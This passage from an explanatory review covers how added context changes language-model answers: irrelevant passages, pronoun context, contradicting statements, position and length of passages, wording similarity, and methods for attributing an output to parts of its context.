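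Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this pattern in eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They made up 10,000 pseudo-words from random letters and combined them into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They put these passages in front of questions from two multiple-choice test sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. They used up to 500 questions from each set and switched off the models' reasoning, or used its lowest setting where they couldn't.

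These models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one (twice for each of the ten passages). For question i, the change Δ_i is the share of correct answers with passages minus the share without. From the changes they calculated two measures:

instability = average of |Δ_i| over all questions

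worst-tail degradation = average fall in the share of correct answers among the 10% of questions that fell most

In the ten-question example, instability is 20%. Worst-tail degradation is 100%, because the worst tenth consists of question 8 alone.

Chance inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even if the passage has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect of chance by comparing groups of runs that were all done without a passage, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from 6.7% to 4.6%. The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro.

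| Model | Accuracy without passage | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
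| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't change, but in the worst tenth of questions its share of correct answers fell by about 20 points. The largest effects were on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Instability there reached 13.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Worst-tail degradation reached 53.2% for Mistral-Large-3.

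Instability is the average size of the change per question, not the percentage of answers that flipped. A value of 5% could mean that one question in twenty changed completely, or that half of them shifted by ten points. The changes on MMLU-Pro were closer to the first pattern, since the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change.

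Selecting the worst tenth also tends to select unlucky runs. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues chose the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the fall in the other half. GPT-5.4 still lost 29 points on MMLU-Pro, so bad luck can't explain the result.

The affected questions differed from model to model. The changes in one half of a model's runs correlated with those in the other half at 0.73 on average, while the average correlation between models was 0.00. Questions that judges flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than others, so the wording of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause. Questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without a passage tended to change more, though the correlation was only 0.21 and didn't predict the direction of the change.

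Contextual entrainment can't be the whole explanation either, because the pseudo-words had very little overlap with the words in the questions or answers. Ordinary web pages, random tokens and earlier questions from the same test also caused instability. Letting a model write out its reasoning helped. GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%.

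Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects. In Liu and Chu's experiments, it reduced the average loss of accuracy after added statements by 40% to 70% in each model family. Zhang and colleagues found more instability after such training. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, while the average change stayed close to zero. The two groups used different models and kinds of text, but average accuracy and instability are also separate properties, so training could improve one while making the other worse.

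### Text that should be neutral

Pseudo-words added to a physics question are easy to count as neutral, because nobody would expect them to help. Deciding what should count as neutral is harder when the added sentence belongs to the same story as the question.

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used sentences about two people whose gender is unknown. In "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", the blank refers to the customer, and the model must fill it with "she" or "he". The researchers then added one of two sentences in front. In one, the technician told the customer that she, the technician, had finished the repair, and in the other the technician was "he". Neither sentence gives the customer's gender, so the answer shouldn't depend on which one was added. The researchers call this stability contextual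 invariance.

The researchers tested 360 sentences on five models with up to 22 billion parameters and collected at least 200 answers in each condition. For comparison, they added unrelated sentences without pronouns, such as "The sky is blue". All five models tended to repeat the gender of the earlier pronoun, especially when it was feminine. In every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the sentences with pronouns changed the answers more than the unrelated sentences did.

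The added sentence also changed how closely the models' answers followed stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues compared the answers with ratings of how feminine people consider each role. Without the added sentence, the ratings correlated with the answers of four of the five models. With it, the correlation disappeared in every case except Llama-3.1-8B after a masculine pronoun, where it weakened. A researcher who tested only isolated sentences might have concluded that stereotypes guide these models' choices whenever they write about a mechanic or a nurse.

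The word "neutral" needs caution for two reasons. Grammar and meaning make the earlier pronoun uninformative, but the genders of two people in a story may well correlate in ordinary text, and a model trained to predict text would learn that correlation. The models may also have linked the blank to the wrong person. When Kumar and colleagues asked them which of the two people the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%, and guessing would give about 50%. If a model treats the blank as referring to the technician, repeating the technician's pronoun is consistent with the earlier text. The model would have misidentified the person, which is a different failure from letting one person's gender affect another's.

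### What remains after the direct effects

Repetition is an obvious explanation for these results, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether it was sufficient. They used Contextuality-by-Default, a method from work on whether two measurements can have fixed values that don't depend on each other. In their study, the two measurements are the technician's pronoun and the customer's pronoun.

1. Take two sentences about the same pair of people, one with the technician's pronoun (T) and one with the customer's (C). Count "she" as +1 and "he" as −1.
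2. Present them in both orders. The experimenter fills in the pronoun in the sentence that comes first, and the model chooses the other.
3. For each order, find the average of T and the average of C. An average of 0 means "she" and "he" were equally common.
4. For each order, find the match score M, the share of runs in which the two pronouns agree minus the share in which they differ. This is the average of T × C.
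5. Add up how far the separate averages move between the orders. This is the direct effect of context on each pronoun.
6. Subtract the direct effect from the change in the match score:

ΔC = |M₁ − M₂| − (|T₁ − T₂| + |C₁ − C₂|)

The subscripts stand for the two orders, and T and C for the averages. If ΔC is above zero, the pair is "contextual", meaning that the agreement between the pronouns changes by more than the separate changes in each pronoun can explain.

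Three invented models show how this works. In each case the experimenter uses "she" and "he" equally often in the first sentence.

| Invented model | M₁ (technician first) | M₂ (customer first) | Direct effect | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first pronoun 90% of the time in both orders | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats it 90% of the time for the customer, but picks the technician's pronoun at random | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
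| Repeats it 90% of the time for the customer, but calls the technician "he" 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, "she" and "he" are equally common for both people in both orders. So each pronoun, considered separately, could have had a value in each run that didn't depend on the order. But if that were true of both pronouns, they would agree equally often in both orders, and they don't. ΔC detects this contradiction. In the third row, the direct effect is large enough to account for the whole change.

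Kumar and colleagues calculated ΔC for 180 pairs of sentences. It was above zero for 19% of pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, 27% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 39% in Gemma-3-12B and 52% in Microsoft's Phi-4. In those pairs, about 34 to 94 per model, the two pronouns are still linked in a way that depends on their order after accounting for the direct effects.

The printed formula for the match score multiplies the separate probabilities of the two pronouns. Under that formula, ΔC could never be satisfied, because |ab − cd| is never more than |a − c| + |b − d| for any numbers between −1 and 1. So the percentages presumably come from how often the two pronouns occurred together, as in the steps above.

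Kumar and colleagues conclude that simple repetition can't explain these cases, but this holds only for repetition that is equally strong in both sentences, as in the first row. The second invented model does nothing except repeat a pronoun in one sentence and guess in the other, and it has a high ΔC, so repetition of varying strength could produce at least some of the contextual pairs. The result is also weak evidence for their suggestion that models may be "actively constructing their inferences" from the other person's pronoun, since ΔC measures only outputs.

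The percentages also depend on details of the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the prompt listed the masculine option first, but only 3% were when it listed the feminine option first. Kumar and colleagues counted a pair as contextual if either order gave a positive ΔC. Sampling error may have made ΔC positive for some borderline pairs, but it probably isn't the main cause. Largely the same pairs were contextual when the researchers changed the amount of randomness in word choice.

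### Text that contradicts a learned association

A learned association is what the model would say without the passage. To measure how far a passage moves the model away from it, let b be the answer the model gives to the question alone and a the answer that the passage asserts. The gap between them is

g = (logit of a) − (logit of b)

and the shift is g with the passage minus g without it. The gap is also the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a is than b, so changes in other tokens don't affect it.

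For example, suppose a model's logit for "Berlin" as the capital of Germany is 8 higher than its logit for "Moscow", which makes "Berlin" about 3,000 times as probable. Adding a passage that gives "Moscow" as the capital reduces the difference to 1 logit. This shift of 7 logits is large, but "Berlin" is still 2.7 times as probable and remains the answer. A shift of 9 would have made "Moscow" more probable.

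Some false statements don't create this kind of conflict. Niu and colleagues told a model that Moscow is the capital of Germany, but then asked about Nigeria. Liu and Chu created a conflict by stating that Tokyo is part of France and then asking which country Tokyo is in. Average accuracy across six models fell from 74.1% to 46.5%. The contradiction did not cause all of this drop, because a true statement about Paris also lowered accuracy, to 55.9%.

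The true statement is the control, and it worked much better for some models than for others. For Mistral-7B with instruction training, accuracy was 80.8% with no added statement, 81.4% after the true statement and 64.6% after the false one, so the contradiction itself seems to have lowered accuracy by about 16 points. For Gemma-2-9B without instruction training, the true statement lowered accuracy more than the false one did, so the model's score after a contradiction is weak evidence of how it handles conflict.

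In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false statement has more effect the more often it appears. They repeated one assertion up to 1,000 times after a question, without argument or evidence. They used six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 2,330 questions from three datasets. Some answers changed almost at once, others changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed.

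Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the effect must level off. Each repetition of a sentence adds the same material to an attention head's weighted average, so the average settles instead of growing. The weights vary with distance, because these models encode relative position by rotating lists of numbers, but the variation is regular enough that its long-run average settles too. Hu and colleagues extend this result through each layer to the logits. So g approaches a limit, and if that limit is below zero, no number of further repetitions will make the model prefer a to b.

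The proof assumes, among other things, an unlimited context window and bounded internal values. A question at the start of the prompt occupies a fixed number of positions, so under these assumptions its share of the average must shrink towards zero as the copies multiply. In the limit, the question seems to matter only through information about it in the repeated sentence or the text that follows. An answer may persist through 1,000 repetitions because the question still has some weight at that length, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for longer prompts.

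In practice, the models' next-token distributions stopped changing much as repetitions increased. Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit of g and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. Averaged over the six models, the predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of change and the number of repetitions.

Each estimate comes from a run on the long prompt itself, so, like Nguyen's rules, it isn't a real forecast. High accuracy therefore shows that the averaging formula approximates the model fairly well. A forecast would have to start from the question alone or from a few repetitions.

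### A shifted probability, a changed answer and a wrong answer

Niu and colleagues found that adding text to questions about capital cities raised the distracting token's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 37. The correct capital still ranked first, so the answers didn't change.

Hu and colleagues separate three kinds of changed answer: from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. The third kind doesn't affect accuracy, and the first two cancel out if they are equally common. A count of changed answers includes all three. When a model chooses words partly at random, a single changed answer may not be an effect of the passage, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran each question many times.

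A researcher needs a standard from outside the two runs to call an answer wrong. Liu and Chu score answers against the facts, so they mark "France" as wrong after the statement that Tokyo is part of France. If the passage came from a novel and the reader asked about its plot, the right answer would be "France" instead of "Japan", even though the logits could be exactly the same.

Probability and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, Niu and colleagues found that a true, related statement raised the correct token's average probability from 0.39 to 0.47. When Liu and Chu put the same kind of statement before questions from the same dataset, the same model's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. Niu and colleagues scored one token at the end of an unfinished sentence, and a related statement gives the model a pattern for finishing it. Liu and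 Chu let the model write a free-form reply to each question and checked whether it contained the right answer.

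## Position, length and wording of a passage

The passage that answers a question may be at the start or end of a prompt, may be surrounded by a few hundred words or a hundred thousand, and may or may not share the question's wording. These differences don't change the information in the passage, so ideally they wouldn't change the model's answer either. Researchers test this by keeping the information fixed while varying the passage's position, its wording and the amount of surrounding text.

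### Crossing position with length

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The museum closes at six on Thursdays" and ends with the question "When does the museum close on Thursdays?" An experimenter adds 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens of other text, called filler, and puts the sentence at the start, middle or end of the filler. Combining the three lengths with the three positions gives a small factorial design with nine conditions. The table shows how many tokens of filler separate the sentence from the question in each condition.

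| Total filler | Sentence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 0 |

If the experimenter tested only the middle position, a fall in accuracy could be due to the length of the filler or to the distance between the sentence and the question, because both quadruple. The other cells help to separate the two. The distance is 8,000 tokens both at the start of the shortest filler and in the middle of the next one, so accuracy should be the same in both if only distance matters. In the last column, the distance stays at zero while the total length grows.

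The kind of filler matters too. If the filler consists of pages about other museums, a longer prompt also contains more wrong closing times. Such pages are distractors, or text that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. The experimenter can separate the effect of distractors from that of length by keeping the number of distractors fixed and padding the prompt with unrelated prose, or by keeping the length fixed and swapping one kind of filler for the other.

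### The "lost in the middle" result

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on position, described in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain the answer.

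Accuracy was usually highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, moving the passage could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The model scored 88.3% with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages. When the right passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, the model scored below 56.1%.

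Liu and colleagues also tested models on a task with almost no language in it. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random codes, and the model had to return the code paired with a given one. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models did worst on pairs in the middle of the list.

"Lost in the Middle" lengthened the prompt in both of its tasks by adding distractors, so its results for different lengths can't separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of more distractors. Its comparison between positions doesn't have this problem, because the number of passages stays the same. The paper calls the advantages of the start and the end "primacy" and "recency", the terms psychologists use for people's memory of lists.

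### The position effect in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage test with eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They asked 500 questions in each of four languages and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of five positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other seven. Most models still had a U-shaped curve. The gaps were often larger in the other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

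The fall from 20 points to two or three probably overstates how much models have improved. Li and colleagues chose their other 19 passages at random, and random passages are much easier distractors than the near-misses a search engine ranks highest. But some of the remaining gap may be chance, because the gap is the best score minus the worst and can never be negative. If a tenth of the answers differed between any two positions for reasons unrelated to position, a test of 500 questions would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points.

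Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger effects with a harder kind of filler. They tested models on school mathematics problems and varied position, length and filler together. In one condition, the filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they moved the problem from the end of the prompt to the middle.

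| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Each cell uses only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. With the problem at the end, accuracy stayed between 86% and 100% at every length, so longer prompts did little harm by themselves. MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy had fallen by 88 points at 64,000 tokens, but it rose by 2 points when the filler was neutral news and encyclopaedia text, so position and length together were not enough to cause the failure in that model. Qwen 2.5-7B still lost about 30 points with the neutral text at the two longer lengths.

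The four newest models (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) all lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler was mathematics problems without solutions. A model could easily solve the wrong problem in such a prompt. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that interference from the other questions might explain much of what they call positional sensitivity. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its end-position score.

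The U shape doesn't appear everywhere. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally did best with text near the end of the prompt, and that in long prompts they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable U shape when a rule for a programming assistant was placed at five positions in a file, although the experiment could have missed a small one. It tentatively attributes this to the fact that such a rule always applies, so no question at the end of the prompt points to it.

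### Causal masking and position encoding

One explanation for the U shape begins with the causal mask, the rule that each position in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If there are three tokens and each position attends equally to every position the mask allows, then after one layer the list of numbers at position 3 is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3.

In the second layer, position 3 again averages the three lists, but they are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the list at position 1, half of the list at position 2 and a third of the list at position 3, so its share becomes ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.61. Early tokens gain influence because the lists at later positions already include them.

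A real transformer also has residual connections, which add the output of attention to a position's existing list instead of replacing it. If each position keeps half of its own list at every layer, the last token's share rises and the middle token has the smallest share.

| Share of the final list at position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
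| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the second row. Without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. This predicts an advantage for the start of the prompt but not for the end.

Wu and colleagues also studied position encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this from position bias, which concerns how an architecture processes order. One type of encoding lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. Another, rotary encoding, rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on each token's position. Wu and colleagues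 show that both can make attention weaken with distance within a layer, which works against the influence of early tokens that grows across layers.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added residual connections to the theory and derived a U-shaped curve for a model with random weights. In the version without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 is the start and 1 the end) after H layers is

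(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This formula rises steeply towards the start of the prompt. Adding the residual connections puts a separate spike at the very last token.

Chowdhury tested the theory by measuring how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the final internal state of an untrained 24-layer model. The ranking of positions matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and removing rotary encoding made almost no difference. After training, the broad U shape remained, with extra spikes where one document ended and the next began.

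This is good evidence that the architecture gives positions unequal influence before training, but it doesn't show how that influence relates to accuracy. An untrained model can't answer questions, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measure tracks retrieval. The predicted spike covers only the last token, which in a typical prompt is part of the question, not the last passage. The advantage of a passage near the end must therefore come at least partly from training or position encoding. Rotary encoding has no effect in the untrained model because attention there is nearly uniform, but this may change with training.

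Interventions on attention also provide some evidence. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports a U-shaped curve of accuracy by position in Qwen3 models and a method for increasing attention to chosen passages. Increasing attention to passages 5 to 25 raised accuracy in the middle enough to invert the U, but increasing it for all the passages sometimes made the U-shaped pattern slightly worse. So the distribution of attention affects accuracy by position, whatever causes the original imbalance.

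### Retrieving a fact and using it

All these experiments require the model to state a fact or solve a problem. A model can also have a fact available and give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Liu and Liu (2026) measured availability and dependence separately for financial reports in *Reading Is Not Using*, which they label a very preliminary draft.

For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They placed it in a condensed company report and asked for an investment judgement. They then replaced the paragraph with each of five neutral paragraphs of the same length, one at a time. The influence of the disclosure at context length ℓ is

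Use(ℓ) = judgement with the disclosure − average judgement with the five neutral paragraphs

They lengthened the context from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. In separate runs, they asked the model directly what the report said about the matter. For their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, the judgement was the probability of recommending a sale. For qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, it was a stated probability that the company would default within a year. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

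| Context length | Qwen3.5-9B: effect on "sell" | Qwen3.5-9B: disclosures retrieved | qwen3.8-max: effect on default probability | qwen3.8-max: completeness of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 | 12 of 12 | +6.06 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | +0.5 | 12 of 12 | +3.79 | 0.76 |
| 32,000 | +0.1 | 12 of 12 | +4.59 | 0.72 |
| 128,000 | +0.4 | 12 of 12 | +3.15 | 0.74 |

At the two longest lengths, the disclosure influenced the smaller model no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, although the model could still report the disclosure's contents. In Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model in the same family, the disclosure had a clear effect at every length, but the effect shrank from 10.5 points to 3.4. The evidence of a decline is weaker for qwen3.8-max, because the fall from 6.06 to 3.15 could be due to chance (p = 0.199).

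Liu and Liu also wrote each disclosure in seven degrees of severity. At 2,000 tokens, replacing the mildest version with the worst raised the smaller model's probability of "sell" by 23 percentage points, but at 128,000 tokens it raised it by only 4. Although the effect was much smaller in the long context, the model still put 79% of pairs in the right order of severity, compared with 93% in the short context.

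They varied distance and total length separately, as in the museum table. With the total fixed at 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made practically no difference. With the distance fixed at 1,000 tokens, increasing the total from 8,000 to 32,000 lowered the influence by 0.8 points. This supports total length as the cause, at least in this model and over this range.

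The retrieval question also differs from the investment question in that it names the subject of the disclosure. A model may need that cue to find the paragraph. But finding it can't be the whole difficulty, because putting a copy of the paragraph directly before the investment question raised the influence at 128,000 tokens to only 1.3 points. The influence was 8.5 points when the model answered the retrieval question first and its answer was placed before the investment question.

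Li and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made DeepSeek models' accuracy more even across positions. In qwen3.8-max, however, no level of reasoning restored the disclosure's influence at 128,000 tokens, and at 2,000 tokens reasoning reduced that influence from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9.

Liu and Liu then tested the 27-billion-parameter model on 20 disclosures that companies had written themselves. Removing a disclosure from a short excerpt changed the probability of "sell" by 3.7 points on average, though the uncertainty range just included zero. Removing it from the complete report had no measurable effect, although the model still retrieved all 20. A complete report also contains more information about the company, which could legitimately reduce the weight of one paragraph, so the constructed reports are better evidence for an effect of length.

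### Following a whole novel

Many uses of long prompts require combining facts from across a text. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, built a test called TLDM from 40 English novels, ten in each of four length ranges. They asked seven models from early 2025 to summarise the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

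They had no human answers to compare with, so they gave each model one chapter at a time and combined its answers. They then scored how closely the model's answer for the whole novel matched the combined answers, from 0 to 1. The table shows three models' scores for plot summaries, by length of novel in tokens. The last column shows the score for randomly paired texts.

| Model | Under 32,000 | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random pairs |
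|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | – | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – | 0.25 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. This conclusion is too strong for GPT-4.1's summaries, which were as consistent for the longest novels as for the shortest. The model's scores for the characters' locations were low throughout and fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Gemma's score of 0.16 is below the score for random pairs, so Gemma may not have produced a summary.

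The score measures consistency, so a model that is consistently wrong could still score well. A good summary of a whole novel might differ from the combined chapter summaries, because later events show which earlier ones mattered. Each length range also contains different novels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Questions about only the first part of a novel give a better comparison. Cutting the later chapters, which these questions didn't need, improved the scores, most of all for short sections of long novels. Shuffling the chapters lowered the scores for summaries and locations when the question covered a short section. Giving the models only the title and author lowered the summary score by about a third, so a model can get a moderate score from what it remembers or can guess about a book.

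### Wording and similarity to the question

A passage can state the same fact using many of a question's words or few of them. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the question "What is the capital of Nigeria?", the sentence "Abuja is the capital of Nigeria" scores 5/7, or 0.71. "The government of Nigeria sits in Abuja" gives the same answer but scores 3/10, or 0.30.

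Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, studied how instruction tuning changes which kinds of passages models follow. They used four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions paired with passages. In two of the sets, the passages contradict well-known facts, so an answer that matches the passage almost certainly comes from it.

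They measured sensitivity with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take five invented passages:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Length in characters | Did the answer follow the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 300 | yes |
| B | 0.4 | 500 | yes |
| C | 0.2 | 900 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | 700 | no |
| E | 0.1 | 1,200 | no |

Pairing each "yes" with each "no" gives six pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the "yes" passage has the higher value, with ties counting as half. For similarity, this is true of every pair except C and D, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For length, it is true only of C and D, so AUROC is 1/6, or 0.17. An AUROC of 0.5 means the characteristic doesn't distinguish the two groups, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to follow passages with lower values.

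Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers. In all four models, AUROC rose during this stage for similarity to the question and fell for length and perplexity. The models increasingly followed passages that were short, fluent and similar to the question. The paper's abstract lists "high length" among the favoured characteristics, but the results show the opposite. In the model that Wangsajaya and colleagues trained themselves, overall accuracy did not improve as these sensitivities increased.

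The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It returned Llama-3.2-1B's sensitivities to roughly their levels before tuning, but strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to similarity. Preferred answers exceeded rejected ones in similarity by an average of 0.031 in the larger model's training data and 0.008 in the smaller model's. This difference in training data is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in size, and the pattern was less consistent in the third set of questions, which ask whether a passage supports a claim.

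AUROC also can't show that wording caused a model to follow a passage, because the passages differ in content as well. A longer passage usually contains more words that the question lacks, which lowers its Jaccard similarity to the question. The preferences for short passages and for similar ones may therefore partly be the same preference.

A controlled test would give the model the same information in different words. Liu and Liu came close to this when they placed different versions of a disclosure directly before the investment question, in a context of 128,000 tokens. A structured statement of the facts, which they wrote themselves, changed the probability of "sell" by 5.6 points, while a copy of the original paragraph had almost no effect. But the statement was also shorter than the paragraph and included only the facts that mattered for the decision, so the experiment doesn't show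 which difference was responsible.

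## Attributing one output to parts of its context

Liu and Liu knew which paragraph to test because they had written it and put it in the report themselves. Someone who gets a chatbot's answer about a fifty-sentence article usually doesn't know which sentences affected it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task of scoring each part of a context for its contribution to a particular response "context attribution". The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents.

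Most methods start by deleting part of the context and measuring the change in the log-probability of the model's original response. Corpus-wide ablations average such changes over thousands of targets, but here the scores apply only to one. To attribute a single sentence of the response, we measure the probability of that sentence given the context and the earlier part of the response.

### Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and gradients

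A sentence's leave-one-out score is the drop in the response's log-probability when we delete only that sentence. This score is easy to interpret, but it can mislead when the context repeats information. Suppose sentences A and B of an article both state that a museum closes at six, and the response is "It closes at six". Both sentences may score near zero, because deleting either one leaves the other in place, even though deleting both could lower the log-probability sharply.

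| Sentences present | Log-probability of the response |
|---|---|
| Neither | −4 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | −1 |
| Both | −1 |

Deleting either A or B from the full article changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. But deleting both lowers the log-probability by 3, which makes the response about 20 times less probable.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them, we start with no sentences, add them one at a time, and record how much each one raises the log-probability of the output. We then average each sentence's contribution over all orders. In our example, whichever of A and B comes first adds 3 and the other adds 0, so each gets 1.5. The values always add up to the difference in log-probability between the full context and no context, which is 3 here.

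Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of deleting A and keeping everything else. Shapley values divide the credit for the total rise of 3 between A and B. A's Shapley value of 1.5 doesn't predict the effect of any actual deletion, since deleting A causes a drop of 0 if B is present and 3 if B is absent. To find out whether the response depends on the fact itself, we have to delete both sentences together, which requires knowing that they state the same fact.

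Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the sentences, which is over a million runs for 20 sentences. Gradient scores take much less computation, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for the whole context. A gradient measures how quickly the log-probability changes as we slightly change the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each sentence by adding up the absolute values of the gradients for its tokens.

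However, a tiny change can have a different effect from a deletion, and measuring that effect can also miss the repeated fact. Suppose we could fade out the two museum sentences by degrees a and b, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), and the log-probability were −1 − 3ab, which reproduces all four values in the table. When both sentences are fully present, fading out either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

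### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

ContextCite estimates the scores from a small number of random ablations:

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability. Record the result as a vector v, with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted.
3. Compute the probability p of the original response given the remaining sentences, and convert it to log-odds, y = ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
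4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Find the constant b and the weights w that minimise

   Σ (y − b − w·v)² + λ Σ |w_j|

6. Use the weight w_j as the score of sentence j.

The fitted formula is called a surrogate model because we use it in place of the language model to predict the effect of a deletion. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Regression with this penalty is called LASSO. Without the penalty, 32 runs could not determine the weights of more than 32 sentences.

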